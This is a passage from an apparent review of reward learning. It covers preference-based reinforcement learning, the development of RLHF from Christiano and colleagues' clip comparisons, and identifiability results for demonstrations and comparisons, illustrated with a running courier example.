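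The route preference function in Google Maps, fitted to 110 million trips, is the largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of. It reflects how travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. To work at this scale, Matt Barnes and colleagues solve the soft version of the problem only for the first part of a route, and use an ordinary search for the path with the highest total reward for the rest. The planning horizon sets where they switch methods, so it is part of the assumed link between rewards and choices.

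## Reward from comparisons of behaviour, 2011 to 2020

Around 2011, several groups of researchers began to build methods that learn from people's judgments of whether one behaviour is better than another. Such methods can be used where nobody can demonstrate the task. Google Maps could learn from 110 million trips because people drive every day. But nobody can show a robot in a swarm how to move, since the goal is set for the whole swarm and nobody knows what each robot should do to reach it. An engineer watching the swarm can still tell when it does better than before.

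### Ranking what a robot tries

*APRIL* (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2012) was motivated by swarm robotics. In this method, a robot tries out a policy and an expert says whether the result is better than the best one so far. The robot then updates a utility function and uses it to pick the next policy. A trajectory's utility is a weighted sum of the shares of time that the robot's sensors and motors spent in various typical configurations.

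The program selects small weights that give the better trajectory in each comparison a utility at least 1 higher than the worse one, with a penalty for any shortfall. If trajectories A, B and C each had their own weight, the judgments "A over B" and "B over C" would produce utilities of 1, 0 and −1. The equal spacing comes from the required gap of 1. A judge with utilities of 2, 1.9 and 0 would have given the same answers.

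To save the expert's time, the robot looks for a policy that could be much better than the current best. Suppose the current best is worth 5. A new policy that is equally likely to be worth 10 or 0 scores 7.5, because the expert would keep the old one if the new one were worth 0. A policy that is certain to be worth 6 scores only 6.

Akrour and colleagues tested their method on two standard problems, driving an underpowered car up a hill and choosing drug doses for a simulated cancer patient. Inverse reinforcement learning, which started with an expert demonstration, found the best policy after about seven rounds for the car and two for the patient. Their method matched it after 15 rounds on both problems, using one yes-or-no answer per round. A program stood in for the expert, so the tests do not show how well the method works with human judges.

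### Learning a policy, a ranking or a utility

Fürnkranz, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2012), in *Preference-based reinforcement learning*, wanted to avoid numerical rewards because they are often arbitrary. An earlier study of cancer treatment, for example, had assigned a reward of −60 to a patient's death. Fürnkranz and colleagues instead started from a partial order of trajectories, which gives up von Neumann and Morgenstern's completeness axiom. If one treatment leaves a smaller tumour and another is less toxic, the two need not be ranked.

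A policy leads to different trajectories with different probabilities, so choosing a policy means choosing a gamble. Fürnkranz and colleagues prefer one policy to another if, for every trajectory, the first policy is at least as likely to do as well as that trajectory or better. This rule leaves many pairs of policies unranked. If A is better than B and B is better than C, an even gamble on A and C gives a better chance of A than taking B for certain, but a worse chance of getting at least B. The rule therefore ranks neither option above the other, whereas cardinal utilities would allow a comparison.

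*Preference-Based Policy Iteration* (Cheng, Fürnkranz and colleagues, 2011) presented a first version of this work. The program tries every action in a state, and after each one follows its current policy until the episode ends. It ranks the actions by their results and learns to predict such rankings for other states. Its new policy chooses the top-ranked action in each state. In this first demonstration, the rankings came from numerical utilities that the program observed, not from people.

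*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) describes a different approach that Aaron Wilson, Alan Fern and Prasad Tadepalli took in 2012. They assumed that the judge has a target policy in mind and prefers whichever trajectory is closer to it, and they estimated this policy directly. Their comparisons were also synthetic.

*A Survey of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (Wirth, Akrour and colleagues, 2017) divides the field into methods that learn a policy, a preference relation or a utility function. Learning a policy avoids having to find a utility, but like a cloned policy, the result doesn't adapt when the environment changes, such as when a road floods. A preference relation can represent a judge who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, but such a cycle leaves no best option. A utility function rules out cycles because it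 scores all trajectories on one scale. Any ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm can maximise it, and most later systems work this way.

### Inverse reinforcement learning as preference elicitation

In decision theory, *preference elicitation* means finding out someone's utilities, typically by offering choices. In *Preference elicitation and inverse reinforcement learning*, Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis (2011) treated inverse reinforcement learning as a case of this in which the observer can only watch the person act. They assumed that the person maximises expected utility, more or less successfully, and that the utility is a discounted sum of rewards.

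Their framework does not require utility to be a sum of rewards. They give the example of a person who collects gold coins in a maze with traps. Her utility is the logarithm of the number of coins if she gets out, and zero otherwise, so the value of another coin depends on how many she already has and on whether she escapes.

Like Ramachandran and Amir, they assumed logit choice on the ordinary long-run value of each action, but they also estimated η, which measures how consistently the person chooses. As in any logit model, behaviour alone cannot separate η from the size of the rewards. In their experiments, the prior separated the two by keeping expected rewards between 0 and 1.

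The learned policies did better than the demonstrator on the demonstrator's own reward function, in both random MDPs and random mazes. As with the courier and the machine that always takes x, this is an improvement only if the demonstrator's departures from the best action are mistakes. The simulated demonstrators did make mistakes, following exactly the logit rule that the method assumes.

### Learning from video clips

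Christiano and colleagues extended learning from comparisons to Atari games and simulated robots with dozens of degrees of freedom. They used neural networks instead of hand-made features, and asked people to compare clips of one or two seconds rather than whole trajectories. They collected about a hundred times as many comparisons as Akrour and colleagues, using less than ten times as much human time.

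Three processes run side by side:

- An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm trains a policy to maximise the predicted reward.
- People watch pairs of clips of this policy and pick the better one, declare a tie or say that they cannot compare them.
- A second neural network, the reward model, adjusts its predictions to fit all the answers so far.

The reward model gives the probability that a person prefers clip 1 to clip 2 as

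1 / (1 + e^−(R₁ − R₂)),

where R₁ and R₂ are the *partial returns*, that is, the sums of the predicted rewards inside each clip. This is the Bradley-Terry model with segments as the options. Training looks for the rewards that make people's answers most probable, and a tie counts as half a vote for each clip.

In the courier's case, a clip of y has a partial return of 1 and a clip of x has a partial return of 0, so the model predicts that people will prefer y 73% of the time. But someone who knows that x leads to the delivery may well prefer x, so some researchers have proposed comparing segments by their regret instead. Fürnkranz and colleagues had noticed a similar ambiguity in chess, where an excellent move may save a player from immediate defeat and still leave a poor position. Chess annotators use separate symbols for the quality of a move and of the resulting position, but people who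 compare clips give only one answer.

People also make occasional errors even when the right answer is obvious, so Christiano and colleagues assumed that 10% of answers are random. This turns a predicted probability P into 0.9P + 0.05. Training minimises the sum of −log(probability) over all answers. Without this assumption, a wrong answer about two clips whose partial returns differ by 10 would add about 10 to the sum. The assumption limits what any answer can add to −log 0.05, or about 3, so a single error distorts the rewards much less.

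Comparisons of equally long clips cannot reveal a constant added to every reward, so Christiano and colleagues set the average reward to zero. Such a constant can change the courier's best choice, because his trips differ in length. It could not do so in the researchers' tasks, because they had made all episodes the same length. They did this because the end of an episode, such as a robot falling over, would have given away information about the goal.

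### What a few thousand comparisons achieved

On eight simulated robot tasks, 700 comparisons were enough to nearly match ordinary training on the true reward. Human answers were usually slightly less useful than synthetic ones computed from the true reward. With 1,400 synthetic comparisons, the method did slightly better than training on the true reward. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the reward model had learned to reward behaviour that usually leads to high rewards later, which makes learning easier.

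The results on seven Atari games, with 5,500 human comparisons per game, were less even. Training on synthetic answers matched or came close to ordinary training on Pong and BeamRider, but not on Breakout or Space Invaders. With human answers, the program failed to finish the first level of Qbert, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. In the racing game Enduro, training on human answers beat ordinary training. A program that moves at random rarely overtakes another car and so rarely scores, but people also favoured clips in which it got closer to overtaking. Each task had only one training run with human answers, so small differences mean little.

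The method also worked where no reward function existed. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips and land upright from 900 comparisons, which the researchers made themselves in less than an hour. Paid contractors who knew nothing about the method made most of the comparisons in the other experiments. Five thousand comparisons took about five hours and would have cost about $36 at the American minimum wage, compared with about $25 for the computing.

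The comparisons had to continue during training. When Christiano and colleagues collected them only at the start, one program learned to avoid losing points in Pong but not to win them, and played endless rallies. Its reward model had been trained on too little of the behaviour that the later policy produced.

They also trained reward models on the true total reward of each clip instead of on comparisons. These totals are cardinal and determine every comparison, but comparisons worked much better on the robot tasks, probably because the size of the rewards varied so much that the totals were hard to predict. On Atari, where the researchers used only the sign of each reward, neither kind of data was consistently better.

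In 2019 Daniel Ziegler and colleagues at OpenAI applied the method to language models, replacing video clips with alternative continuations of a text. In 2020 Nisan Stiennon and colleagues used it to train models that summarise Reddit posts. OpenAI used it in 2022 to train InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. In 2023 direct preference optimisation removed the need for a separate reward model.

### One model for many kinds of behaviour

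By 2020 researchers had inferred rewards from demonstrations, comparisons, pushes on a robot's arm and several other kinds of behaviour. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, proposed a single model for all of them. A person chooses an option c from a *choice set*, and a *grounding function* ψ maps each option to a distribution over the robot's trajectories ξ. The person chooses by logit on expected reward:

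P(c) is proportional to exp(β E[r(ξ)]), with ξ drawn from ψ(c).

The number β plays the same role as η above.

| Behaviour | Choice set | What an option stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | the two clips | the clip itself |
| Demonstration | every trajectory the person could have performed | the trajectory itself |
| Correction | every possible push on the arm | the planned movement, bent smoothly through the new point |
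| Switching the robot off | switching it off or doing nothing | the movement so far followed by standing still, or the full planned movement |
| Instruction | every instruction the person might have given | a random trajectory that fits the words |

The choice set matters most for behaviour that doesn't look like a choice, such as giving an instruction. A robot told "Do not go into the water" could obey by standing still. But someone who wanted it to stand still would probably have said so, and the robot can infer this if it considers the other instructions the person could have given.

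For the chooser with utilities of 2, 1 and 0, and with β = 1, the formula gives the logit probabilities. If A, B and C are the only possible trajectories, a demonstration is a choice from all three, with probabilities of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. The odds of choosing A over B are the same when only those two are compared, so demonstrations and comparisons lead to the same utilities.

Wirth and colleagues had suggested a simpler link, treating a demonstration as preferred to every other trajectory. If we count these preferences as separate comparisons, we get a different probability. The chance that C wins one comparison with A and another with B is 0.119 × 0.269, or 0.032, while the chance that she demonstrates C is 0.090. Counting the preferences separately therefore overstates the evidence from one choice.

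### What the model assumes

The formula assumes that a single reward function explains everything the person does. If an uncertain option is valued by its expected reward, the formula also assumes the independence axiom. It assumes Luce's choice axiom too, and so has the same problem with red and blue buses. However, the reward can be assigned to a whole trajectory, so the formula can represent the passenger who judges a journey by its worst leg.

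Jeon and colleagues warn that an observer may be wrong about the choice set, because he cannot see the alternatives to a demonstration. Suppose A was never available. The chooser then takes B 73% of the time and C 27%. An observer who thinks A was available still gets the difference between B and C right, because the odds of B against C do not depend on which other options are available. But he will conclude that A is far worse than C, and his estimate of A will keep falling as he sees more choices.

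The value of β is another assumption. Jeon and colleagues justify the logit formula by supposing that a person is content to fall short of the best option by some average amount ε. The logit formula then gives the most random choices that achieve this. But the same ε can require a different β when the set of options changes. With β = 1, our chooser falls short by 0.269 on average when she picks from A and B, and by 0.425 when she picks from all three options. To fall short by only 0.269 with three options, she would need a β of about 1.44, which would raise the odds of A against B from 2.7 to 4.2. This justification is therefore not a reason to use the same β for comparisons as for demonstrations. Jeon and colleagues do allow a different β for each kind of behaviour, but the observer has to know or estimate each one.

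### Whole trips or one action at a time

In the table, a demonstration is a single choice of a whole trajectory. Jeon and colleagues also mention a version in which the person chooses one action at a time, with probabilities given by a logit model of each action's long-run value under optimal behaviour, as in Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis's model.

Suppose the short trip y is worth 2 to the courier, and two customers at u are also worth 2 each, but he can serve only one, so all three trips have a return of 2. If he chooses among whole trips, he makes each of them a third of the time. If he chooses one action at a time, x and y are equally good, so he takes y half the time and serves each customer a quarter of the time. These are the shares of the car and the two buses in the commuter's problem. The second answer is more plausible if the customers are interchangeable to him. If the long-run values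 were calculated with the soft Bellman equation, he would again make each trip a third of the time.

The two versions also differ when outcomes depend on chance. In the earlier example where the road floods half the time, choosing by action makes x and y equally likely. Ziebart's 2008 method gave x a probability of 61%, as though the courier could choose the weather. Choosing among whole trajectories makes x even more likely, because the formula ignores how likely each kind of weather is. The dry trip, y and the flooded trip have returns of 2, 1 and 0, like A, B and C. Adding the probabilities of the dry and flooded trips gives x 0.665 + 0.090 = 0.755, or about 76%.

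The grounding function in Jeon and colleagues' model can correct this. If the options are the actions x and y, and ψ maps x to an even mixture of the dry trip and the flooded trip, both options have an expected reward of 1. The problem therefore comes from treating trajectories as the options when the person controls only part of what happens.

### Using both kinds of data

If a person's choices are independent given the reward function, an observer can combine evidence from different kinds of behaviour by multiplying the probabilities of the choices. Jeon and colleagues used this idea to study which kind of data a robot should request. In grid worlds with simulated people who made no errors, demonstrations narrowed down the reward function fastest at first, and comparisons were more useful later for refining it. Using both gave better results than demonstrations alone and took fewer questions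 than comparisons alone.

Borja Ibarz and colleagues combined human demonstrations with preference comparisons in 2018, for Atari games. As *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019) explains, they first trained the agent on the demonstrations and then added these to the comparisons, assuming that a human trajectory is always better than one of the agent's. This gives the reward model many more comparisons without further human labelling, but the assumption becomes false once the agent plays better than the human.

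When people can choose how to give feedback, that choice is evidence too. Someone who switches a robot off could have corrected its movement instead, so they presumably thought stopping it was better. Jeon and colleagues call the choice of feedback type a *meta-choice* and model it with the same formula. Multiplying the probabilities of the separate pieces of feedback leaves this evidence out.

In *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026) use both kinds of learning to infer moral values. They give each value its own reward function and describe a person's *value system* by the weights she puts on the values. Their method has to learn both what each value means in a given setting and how much it matters to each person. They tested it in two simulations, one about firefighters and one about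 drivers choosing routes through a road network modelled on Shanghai's.

Correlations between the values made the drivers' weights harder to learn. If the fastest route is usually also the cheapest, for example, it is hard to tell from most trips how a driver weighs time against money. Someone who can choose which routes to compare can look for pairs where one is faster and the other cheaper.

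## What demonstrations and comparisons each determine: results since 2021

Some features of a reward function stay unknown however many demonstrations or comparisons an observer sees. Since 2021, researchers have worked out in general which features these are for each kind of data. Their results assume that the observer has unlimited data and a correct model of how the chooser decides, so any remaining uncertainty about the reward comes from the kind of data collected.

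### Potential shaping

Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell introduced potential shaping in 1999 as a way to give a learning program hints without changing what it should do. It assigns a number Φ(s), the *potential*, to each state s, with a potential of 0 for the end of the task. A step from s to s′ then earns an extra

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Over several steps, shaping adds each state's potential on arrival and subtracts it on departure, so the intermediate potentials cancel. Skalse and colleagues show that the return of an n-step segment changes by γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀), and that the return of a complete trajectory changes only by −Φ(s₀), regardless of what follows s₀. The long-run value of every action in s falls by Φ(s). The differences between actions therefore stay the same, and so do the choices of both optimal and soft-optimal agents.

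For example, we can give u a potential of 2 and s a potential of 0.

| Rewards | x | y | Action at u | Trip through u | Short trip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Shaped | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |

A soft-optimal courier takes x with probability 0.731 under both reward functions, so no record of his trips can distinguish them. Comparisons of segments can, because a judge who compares clips by their partial returns prefers a clip of x to a clip of y with probability 0.269 under the original rewards and 0.731 under the shaped ones.

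The difference matters if the environment changes. Suppose x later leads straight to the end of the trip. Under the original rewards, x is then worth 0 and the best action is y, but under the shaped rewards, x is still worth 2 and remains the best action.

This is consistent with Ng, Harada and Russell's proof that potential shaping preserves the optimal policies in every environment, because the extra reward in their proof depends on where the step actually leads. If x leads to the end, its extra reward is 0 and y remains the best action. But an observer who has recorded a reward of 2 for x itself will assign x that reward wherever it leads.

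### What each kind of data leaves open

Skalse and colleagues also use four other transformations of the reward:

- *Positive scaling* multiplies every reward by the same positive number.
- A *zero-preserving monotonic transformation* keeps the order of the rewards for single steps and keeps zero at zero, but can change the sizes of the rewards.
- *Redistribution over next states* applies when the reward may depend on where an action leads. It changes the rewards for the possible results of an action but keeps their average.
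- An *optimality-preserving transformation* can change the rewards in any way that keeps the same actions optimal. Formally, there must be a new value Ψ(s) for each state such that the expected reward plus γΨ(s′) equals Ψ(s) for the optimal actions and is lower for all others.

The table lists the changes to the reward that leave each kind of data unchanged. In the last column, x, y and u are the rewards of the courier's three actions, and he always starts at s.

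| Unlimited data on | Changes that make no difference | Known about the courier |
|---|---|---|
| An optimal policy | Optimality-preserving transformations | x + u > y |
| A soft-optimal policy | Potential shaping and redistribution over next states | x + u − y = 1 |
| Noisy comparisons of segments | None | x = 0, y = 1, u = 2 |
| Noiseless comparisons of segments | Positive scaling, and in some environments every zero-preserving monotonic transformation | x = 0 and 0 < y < u |
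| Noisy comparisons of full trajectories | Potential shaping with the same potential at every starting state | x + u − y = 1 |
| Noiseless comparisons of full trajectories | The same shaping, positive scaling and possibly others | x + u > y |
| Preferences over gambles on full trajectories | The same shaping and positive scaling | x + u > y |

The table leaves out rewards for steps that never occur, which these data cannot determine. "Optimal policy" here means one that takes each optimal action some of the time, so that the observer can see ties. "Noisy" means logit choice with a known β. An observer who does not know β cannot determine the scale of the rewards from any of these data.

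Demonstrations from Ramachandran and Amir's demonstrator, who plans as if he will never make a mistake, leave exactly the same ambiguity about the reward function as demonstrations from a soft-optimal one. The row on gambles restates von Neumann and Morgenstern's result that utility is unique up to positive scaling and an added constant, since giving every starting state the same potential adds the same constant to the return of every trajectory. The courier has only two possible trips, so gambles on them reveal no more than which one he prefers.

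Comparisons of full trajectories reveal more if the trajectories start in different places. Suppose the courier sometimes starts his day at u. If a judge finds the trip from u exactly as good as the trip from s through u, then x is worth 0.

The surprisingly strong result for noisy comparisons of segments depends on allowing segments of any length, including empty ones. Comparisons of equal-length clips, such as those Christiano and colleagues used, do not determine whether a constant has been added to every reward. Comparing the two-step trip through u with the single step y would determine that constant. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on route choice, notes that such a constant is harmless only if episode length is fixed or otherwise controlled.

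Every kind of data in the table except noiseless comparisons is sufficient to find an optimal policy in the environment where the data were collected. Noiseless comparisons can't distinguish rewards of 0, 1 and 2 from rewards of 0, 1 and 200, because both rank all segments in the same order. But if the road to u floods with probability 0.6, x has an expected return of 0.8 with the first set of rewards and 80 with the second, so the best action is y in the first case and x in the second.

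### Why noisy comparisons determine more

A logit judge provides more information than a judge who makes no mistakes, because she makes more mistakes when two options are close. If A has a utility of 2 and B has a utility of 1, she picks A over B 73% of the time. If A's utility is 100 instead, she practically always picks A. A judge who makes no mistakes picks A every time in both cases.

Skalse and colleagues stress that many other kinds of noise don't reveal how much better one option is than another. If a judge picks the worse option 10% of the time, however large the gap, she picks A over B 90% of the time whether A is slightly better or much better, so even unlimited answers reveal only the ranking.

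Assuming the wrong link also distorts the distances between rewards, though only modestly in the courier's case. Suppose an observer learns the rewards for y and the delivery by comparing each with an empty clip, and assumes a normal link when the true link is logit. He will predict that the courier switches to y once the chance of a flood exceeds 48%, but the true threshold is 50%. If the delivery were worth 6, he would predict a threshold of 78% instead of 83%.

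### Assuming some of the rewards

One remedy is to assume some rewards are known. In 2002, Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar proved that the choices of an agent with private shocks determine its rewards essentially up to potential shaping, provided the observer knows the transition probabilities and the discount factor. Kang restates their result for soft-optimal policies, and *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends it to continuous states and actions.

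Rawat and Rust explain the gap by counting. With |S| states and |A| actions in each, there are |S| × |A| unknown rewards. The choice probabilities in each state must add up to 1, so only |S| × (|A| − 1) of them are independent. The observer is one number short in each state and can make up for it by assuming a value for the reward of one *anchor action* there.

Suppose we know that y is worth 1 and the action at u is worth 2. By Hotz and Miller's method, the courier's log-odds of 1 for x against y give x a long-run value of 2. All of that value comes from the delivery, so the reward for x itself is 0.

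Economists often set the anchors to zero. If we do that for y and the action at u, the reward for x comes out as 1. The model still fits the courier's behaviour perfectly. But if x later leads straight to the end, the model predicts he will take x with probability 0.731, when the true probability is 0.269.

Van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2025), in *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, show that knowing the average reward in each state under some reference policy works as well as knowing the reward of one action. A researcher could estimate this average from a separate sample with directly observed rewards, or assume that the rewards in each state add up to zero. That assumption needs as much justification as any other anchor.

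Another assumption is that the reward depends only on the state. Then x and y must earn the same reward, so the long-run difference of 1 between them can only come from the delivery. In 2018 Justin Fu and colleagues developed a method that learns a reward for each state and, separately, a potential that absorbs the shaping. Rawat and Rust describe a test on a simulated four-legged robot that lost the use of two legs after training. A policy trained by imitation failed completely, but the robot learned to crawl with the reward from Fu and colleagues' method.

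Fu and colleagues' guarantee also requires that actions have deterministic outcomes. If rewards depend on the action, as the courier's do, assuming they don't gives the wrong answer. It would put the value of his delivery at 1 instead of 2.

### A second environment or a second expert

An observer can avoid such assumptions by watching the same person in different circumstances. In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) considered two soft-optimal agents with the same reward function but different transition probabilities or discount factors. A change to the reward leaves both policies the same only if it is potential shaping in both environments. If the environments differ enough to rule out all such changes except adding a constant, the two policies determine the reward up to that constant.

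The courier's usual behaviour implies that x + u − y = 1. If we also watch him when the road floods half the time, and he takes x on half the days, then x + u/2 − y = 0. Subtracting the second equation from the first gives u/2 = 1, so the delivery is worth 2 and x is worth 1 less than y. The shaped rewards of 2, 1 and 0 don't fit this behaviour, because they predict that he will still take x with probability 0.731.

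We still cannot determine a constant added to both x and y. This constant cannot affect the courier's choices as long as no action leads back to s.

Cao and colleagues' condition is hard to check directly. Rolland and colleagues found an equivalent condition that a computer can check, based on the rank of a matrix built from the transition probabilities and discount factors. It extends to any number of experts and also covers experts who act in the same environment but discount the future differently. A second courier who gives later rewards half the weight satisfies x + u/2 − y = 0, as in the flooding example. However, the observer must know both discount factors.

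Even when the condition holds, the estimates can be too imprecise to be useful. If the road floods on only 1% of days in the second environment, the equations still have the same solution, but estimating the delivery's value with a standard error of 0.5 would take about 400,000 days in each environment, compared with about 145 if the road floods half the time. Rolland and colleagues also warn that small errors in the estimated transition probabilities can change the rank of the matrix, so they give a separate condition for estimated probabilities.

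The observer cannot learn some rewards, however many experts they watch. Rolland and colleagues proved this for environments with an *exogenous variable*, such as the weather, which changes over time in a way that depends only on its own previous value. If rain lowers the courier's reward by 5 whatever he does, the penalty never affects his choices, because he can't influence the weather. The observer therefore can't infer from his behaviour how much he dislikes rain, and although they can still predict his route, they can't predict how much he would pay to move somewhere drier.

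An observer who can choose the environments can make them as informative as possible. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives the example of asking a driver to cross several kinds of terrain. If the observer can choose any environments, a small number is enough to remove the ambiguity that comes from watching only some of them. If the choice is restricted, a simple algorithm that always picks the next most informative environment does nearly as well as possible. All these methods assume that the person's reward function stays the same across environments.

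Using a learned reward in a different environment is even riskier if the reward can depend on where an action leads. Suppose the road floods half the time during training. A reward for x of 0 whatever the weather then has the same average as a reward of 5 on dry days and −5 on flooded ones. If the city later fixes the road so that it no longer floods, the second reward function gives the courier 5 for every trip along it.

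Skalse and colleagues proved a general version of this. Suppose the learner's data depend on the reward only through the long-run values of actions, as a soft-optimal agent's behaviour does. If an action's transition probabilities then change, the data place no constraint on its expected reward in the new environment. Requiring the reward to depend only on the state and action removes this problem, although potential shaping can still leave the reward ambiguous.

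### Combining demonstrations with comparisons

Skalse and colleagues also proved that combining two kinds of data reduces the ambiguity whenever each provides information that the other does not. Comparisons of one-step clips show that y is 1 more than x and that the delivery's reward, u, is 1 more than y, but they do not determine a constant added to all three rewards. The courier's trips show that x + u − y = 1. Combining these results gives x = 0, y = 1 and u = 2, without any anchors or floods.

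This works only if the observer knows how consistent the courier and the judge are. Suppose the judge's β is 2, but the observer assumes that both have a β of 1. He will overestimate the differences between clips by a factor of two and infer rewards of −1, 1 and 3. These rewards fit all the data, but if the road floods half the time, they will lead him to predict that the courier takes x with probability 0.378 instead of 0.5.

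In a single environment, most kinds of data leave similar ambiguities about the reward function, so combining them often helps less than in this example. Skalse and colleagues therefore expect combining data from several environments to help more.

### Predictions that do not need the true reward

Many predictions are the same for every reward function that fits the data. Van der Laan and colleagues prove this for the difference in expected return between any two policies, as long as the transition probabilities and discount factor stay the same. Potential shaping changes every policy's expected return by the same amount, so it doesn't affect the difference.

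The logarithm of the probability that the agent takes each action is a convenient reward function for such calculations. For the courier, this gives −0.31 for x, −1.31 for y and 0 for the action at u. These values are a shaped version of the rewards 0, 1 and 2, and they correctly imply that always taking x is worth 0.1 more than taking it nine times in ten. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) concludes that behaviour cloning is enough to compare policies in a fixed environment, since a cloned policy already provides these probabilities.

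The same method can predict what the agent will do when some of his options disappear. Suppose two customers are waiting at u, and the courier goes there on 84.5% of days and serves each of them equally often. These frequencies are enough to predict that he will go to u on 73.1% of days if one customer moves away. To predict the effect of a new customer, we would also need to know what she is worth to him.

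Other predictions depend on which of the fitting reward functions is the true one. The table gives the probability that a soft-optimal courier takes x after various changes, under the original rewards of 0, 1 and 2 and under the shaped rewards of 2, 1 and 0.

| Change | Original rewards | Shaped rewards |
|---|---|---|
| A bonus worth 1 for taking y | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| The reward for the action at u doubles | 0.953 | 0.731 |
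| Later rewards count half as much | 0.500 | 0.731 |
| The road floods half the time | 0.500 | 0.731 |
| x leads straight to the end | 0.269 | 0.731 |

The bonus has a predictable effect because it adds a known amount to the return of one trip. Doubling the reward at u adds an amount that depends on that unknown reward, and the last three changes alter how much of the later reward counts towards x.

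The economists Myrto Kalouptsidi, Paul Scott and Eduardo Souza-Rodrigues studied such predictions in 2021. Rawat and Rust report that predicted behaviour and welfare can be sensitive to the assumptions used to determine the reward, but that important classes of predictions are not. An economist can therefore first check whether a forecast depends on these assumptions, and look for a second environment only if it does.

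### Comparisons in limited supply

With unlimited data, the observer sees every pair compared so often that he knows the exact probability of each answer. In practice, he may see each pair only once. Skalse and colleagues leave open how much he can learn from a limited number of demonstrations or comparisons.

A single answer shows which option the judge prefers but not by how much. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) also uses response times, because people often answer faster when their preference is stronger. Some people are faster than others, so the method can rank each person's answers separately. It then fits utilities that differ more between the two options in pairs that person answered faster. In tests with simulated choices and response times, it performed as well as an ordinary Bradley-Terry model while using 61% to 83% of the data. How well it works with real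 response times depends on how closely they follow preference strength.

Without such extra information, the observer has to work out differences in utility from chains of comparisons. If people compare A with B and B with C, he can add the two differences to get the difference between A and C. But if they compare only A with B and C with D, adding any number to the utilities of both C and D doesn't change the fit, so he can't tell whether A is better than C, even with a million answers about each pair.

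A chain of comparisons does not always determine finite utilities. If A beats B in all five of their comparisons, a Bradley-Terry model without further assumptions fits best when the gap between their utilities is infinite. In 1957 the mathematician Lester Ford showed that the best-fitting utilities are finite and unique up to an added constant exactly when, for every split of the options into two groups, some option in each group has beaten an option in the other at least once.

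For options that are far apart, a chain of comparisons between neighbouring options can be more informative than a direct comparison. Suppose A's utility is 6 higher than G's, and five other options are evenly spaced between them. In 600 direct comparisons, a logit judge will pick G only once or twice, and the estimated difference in utility will have a standard error of roughly 0.8. Splitting the 600 comparisons equally among the six neighbouring pairs reduces the standard error to 0.55.

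A reward function that depends on features can relate options even when no chain of comparisons links them. In the earlier example of the commuter, a model like McFadden's, fitted to bus and car trips, could predict demand for a tram that did not exist yet. This works only if the options people compare vary enough to separate the effects of the features.

Chatbot data usually lack chains of comparisons linking different prompts, because people compare two answers to the same prompt. Adding a different constant to the rewards for each prompt therefore changes none of the predicted comparisons. It also doesn't affect the choice between answers to one prompt. But if a reward model gives a recipe 3 and a legal summary 1, the comparisons provide no direct evidence that the recipe is the better answer. The difference depends on how the neural network generalises from one prompt to another.

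## When the assumed model of the chooser is wrong

Even unlimited data determine a reward function, up to known ambiguities, only if the observer has the right model of the chooser. If the model is wrong, more data only make the observer more confident in the wrong reward function. The model can be wrong because people forget things, give in to temptation and judge a clip by what they expect to happen after it ends.

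### Any reward fits any behaviour

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) ask what an observer can infer without assuming any model of the chooser. They describe a person by a reward function R and a *planner* p, a rule that turns any reward function into a policy. The planner contains all the person's skill, mistakes and biases. The observer knows the person's whole policy π and looks for pairs (p, R) for which p(R) = π.

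Every reward function belongs to such a pair, because there is always a planner that ignores R and produces π. If the courier always takes x, all of these explanations fit:

| Planner | Reward for x | Reward for y | Reward at u |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximises return | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Minimises return | 0 | −1 | −2 |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Ignores rewards and takes x | 0 | 0 | 0 |

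A machine that believed the explanation in the second row would try to help the courier by sending him on the short trip. Watching him in a second environment can remove ambiguity when the model is right, but it doesn't help here, because someone who minimises −R behaves exactly like someone who maximises R, whether or not the road floods. Armstrong and Mindermann also apply an earlier theorem about the worst case. If every reward function remains possible, then for every policy the machine could follow, there is some reward function under which it falls short of the optimum by at least half the largest possible shortfall.

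Preferring the simplest explanation that fits, as scientists often do with this kind of problem, does not rule out the last two rows of the table. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it. For any pair that fits, applying p to R is a short step that produces π, so no such pair can be much simpler than π. The pairs in the last two rows need little more than a program for π, so they are about as simple as any explanation can be. The reward in the third row, for example, is 1 for whatever π does and 0 for anything else. Simplicity also gives no reason to prefer a reward function to its opposite, because changing the first row into the second takes only two minus signs.

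The simplicity argument fails even though a reward function often describes behaviour much more compactly than a list of what the courier does on every road and in all weathers. If the shortest program for π works out the best trip from rewards of 0, 1 and 2, the explanation in the third row can include that same program and assign a reward of 1 to whatever action it outputs.

The argument has two weaker points. Program length depends on the programming language, and a language designed to express the true pair in a single symbol would make that pair the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages as unreasonable, but there is no agreed definition of a reasonable one. Their claim that the true pair is more complex than the absurd ones is also only a conjecture. They argue that a true account of human bias would need a lot of detail, such as why irrelevant numbers seem to affect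 what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. The main conclusion doesn't need this conjecture, because it holds as long as the absurd pairs are about as simple as the true one.

### How much an observer has to assume

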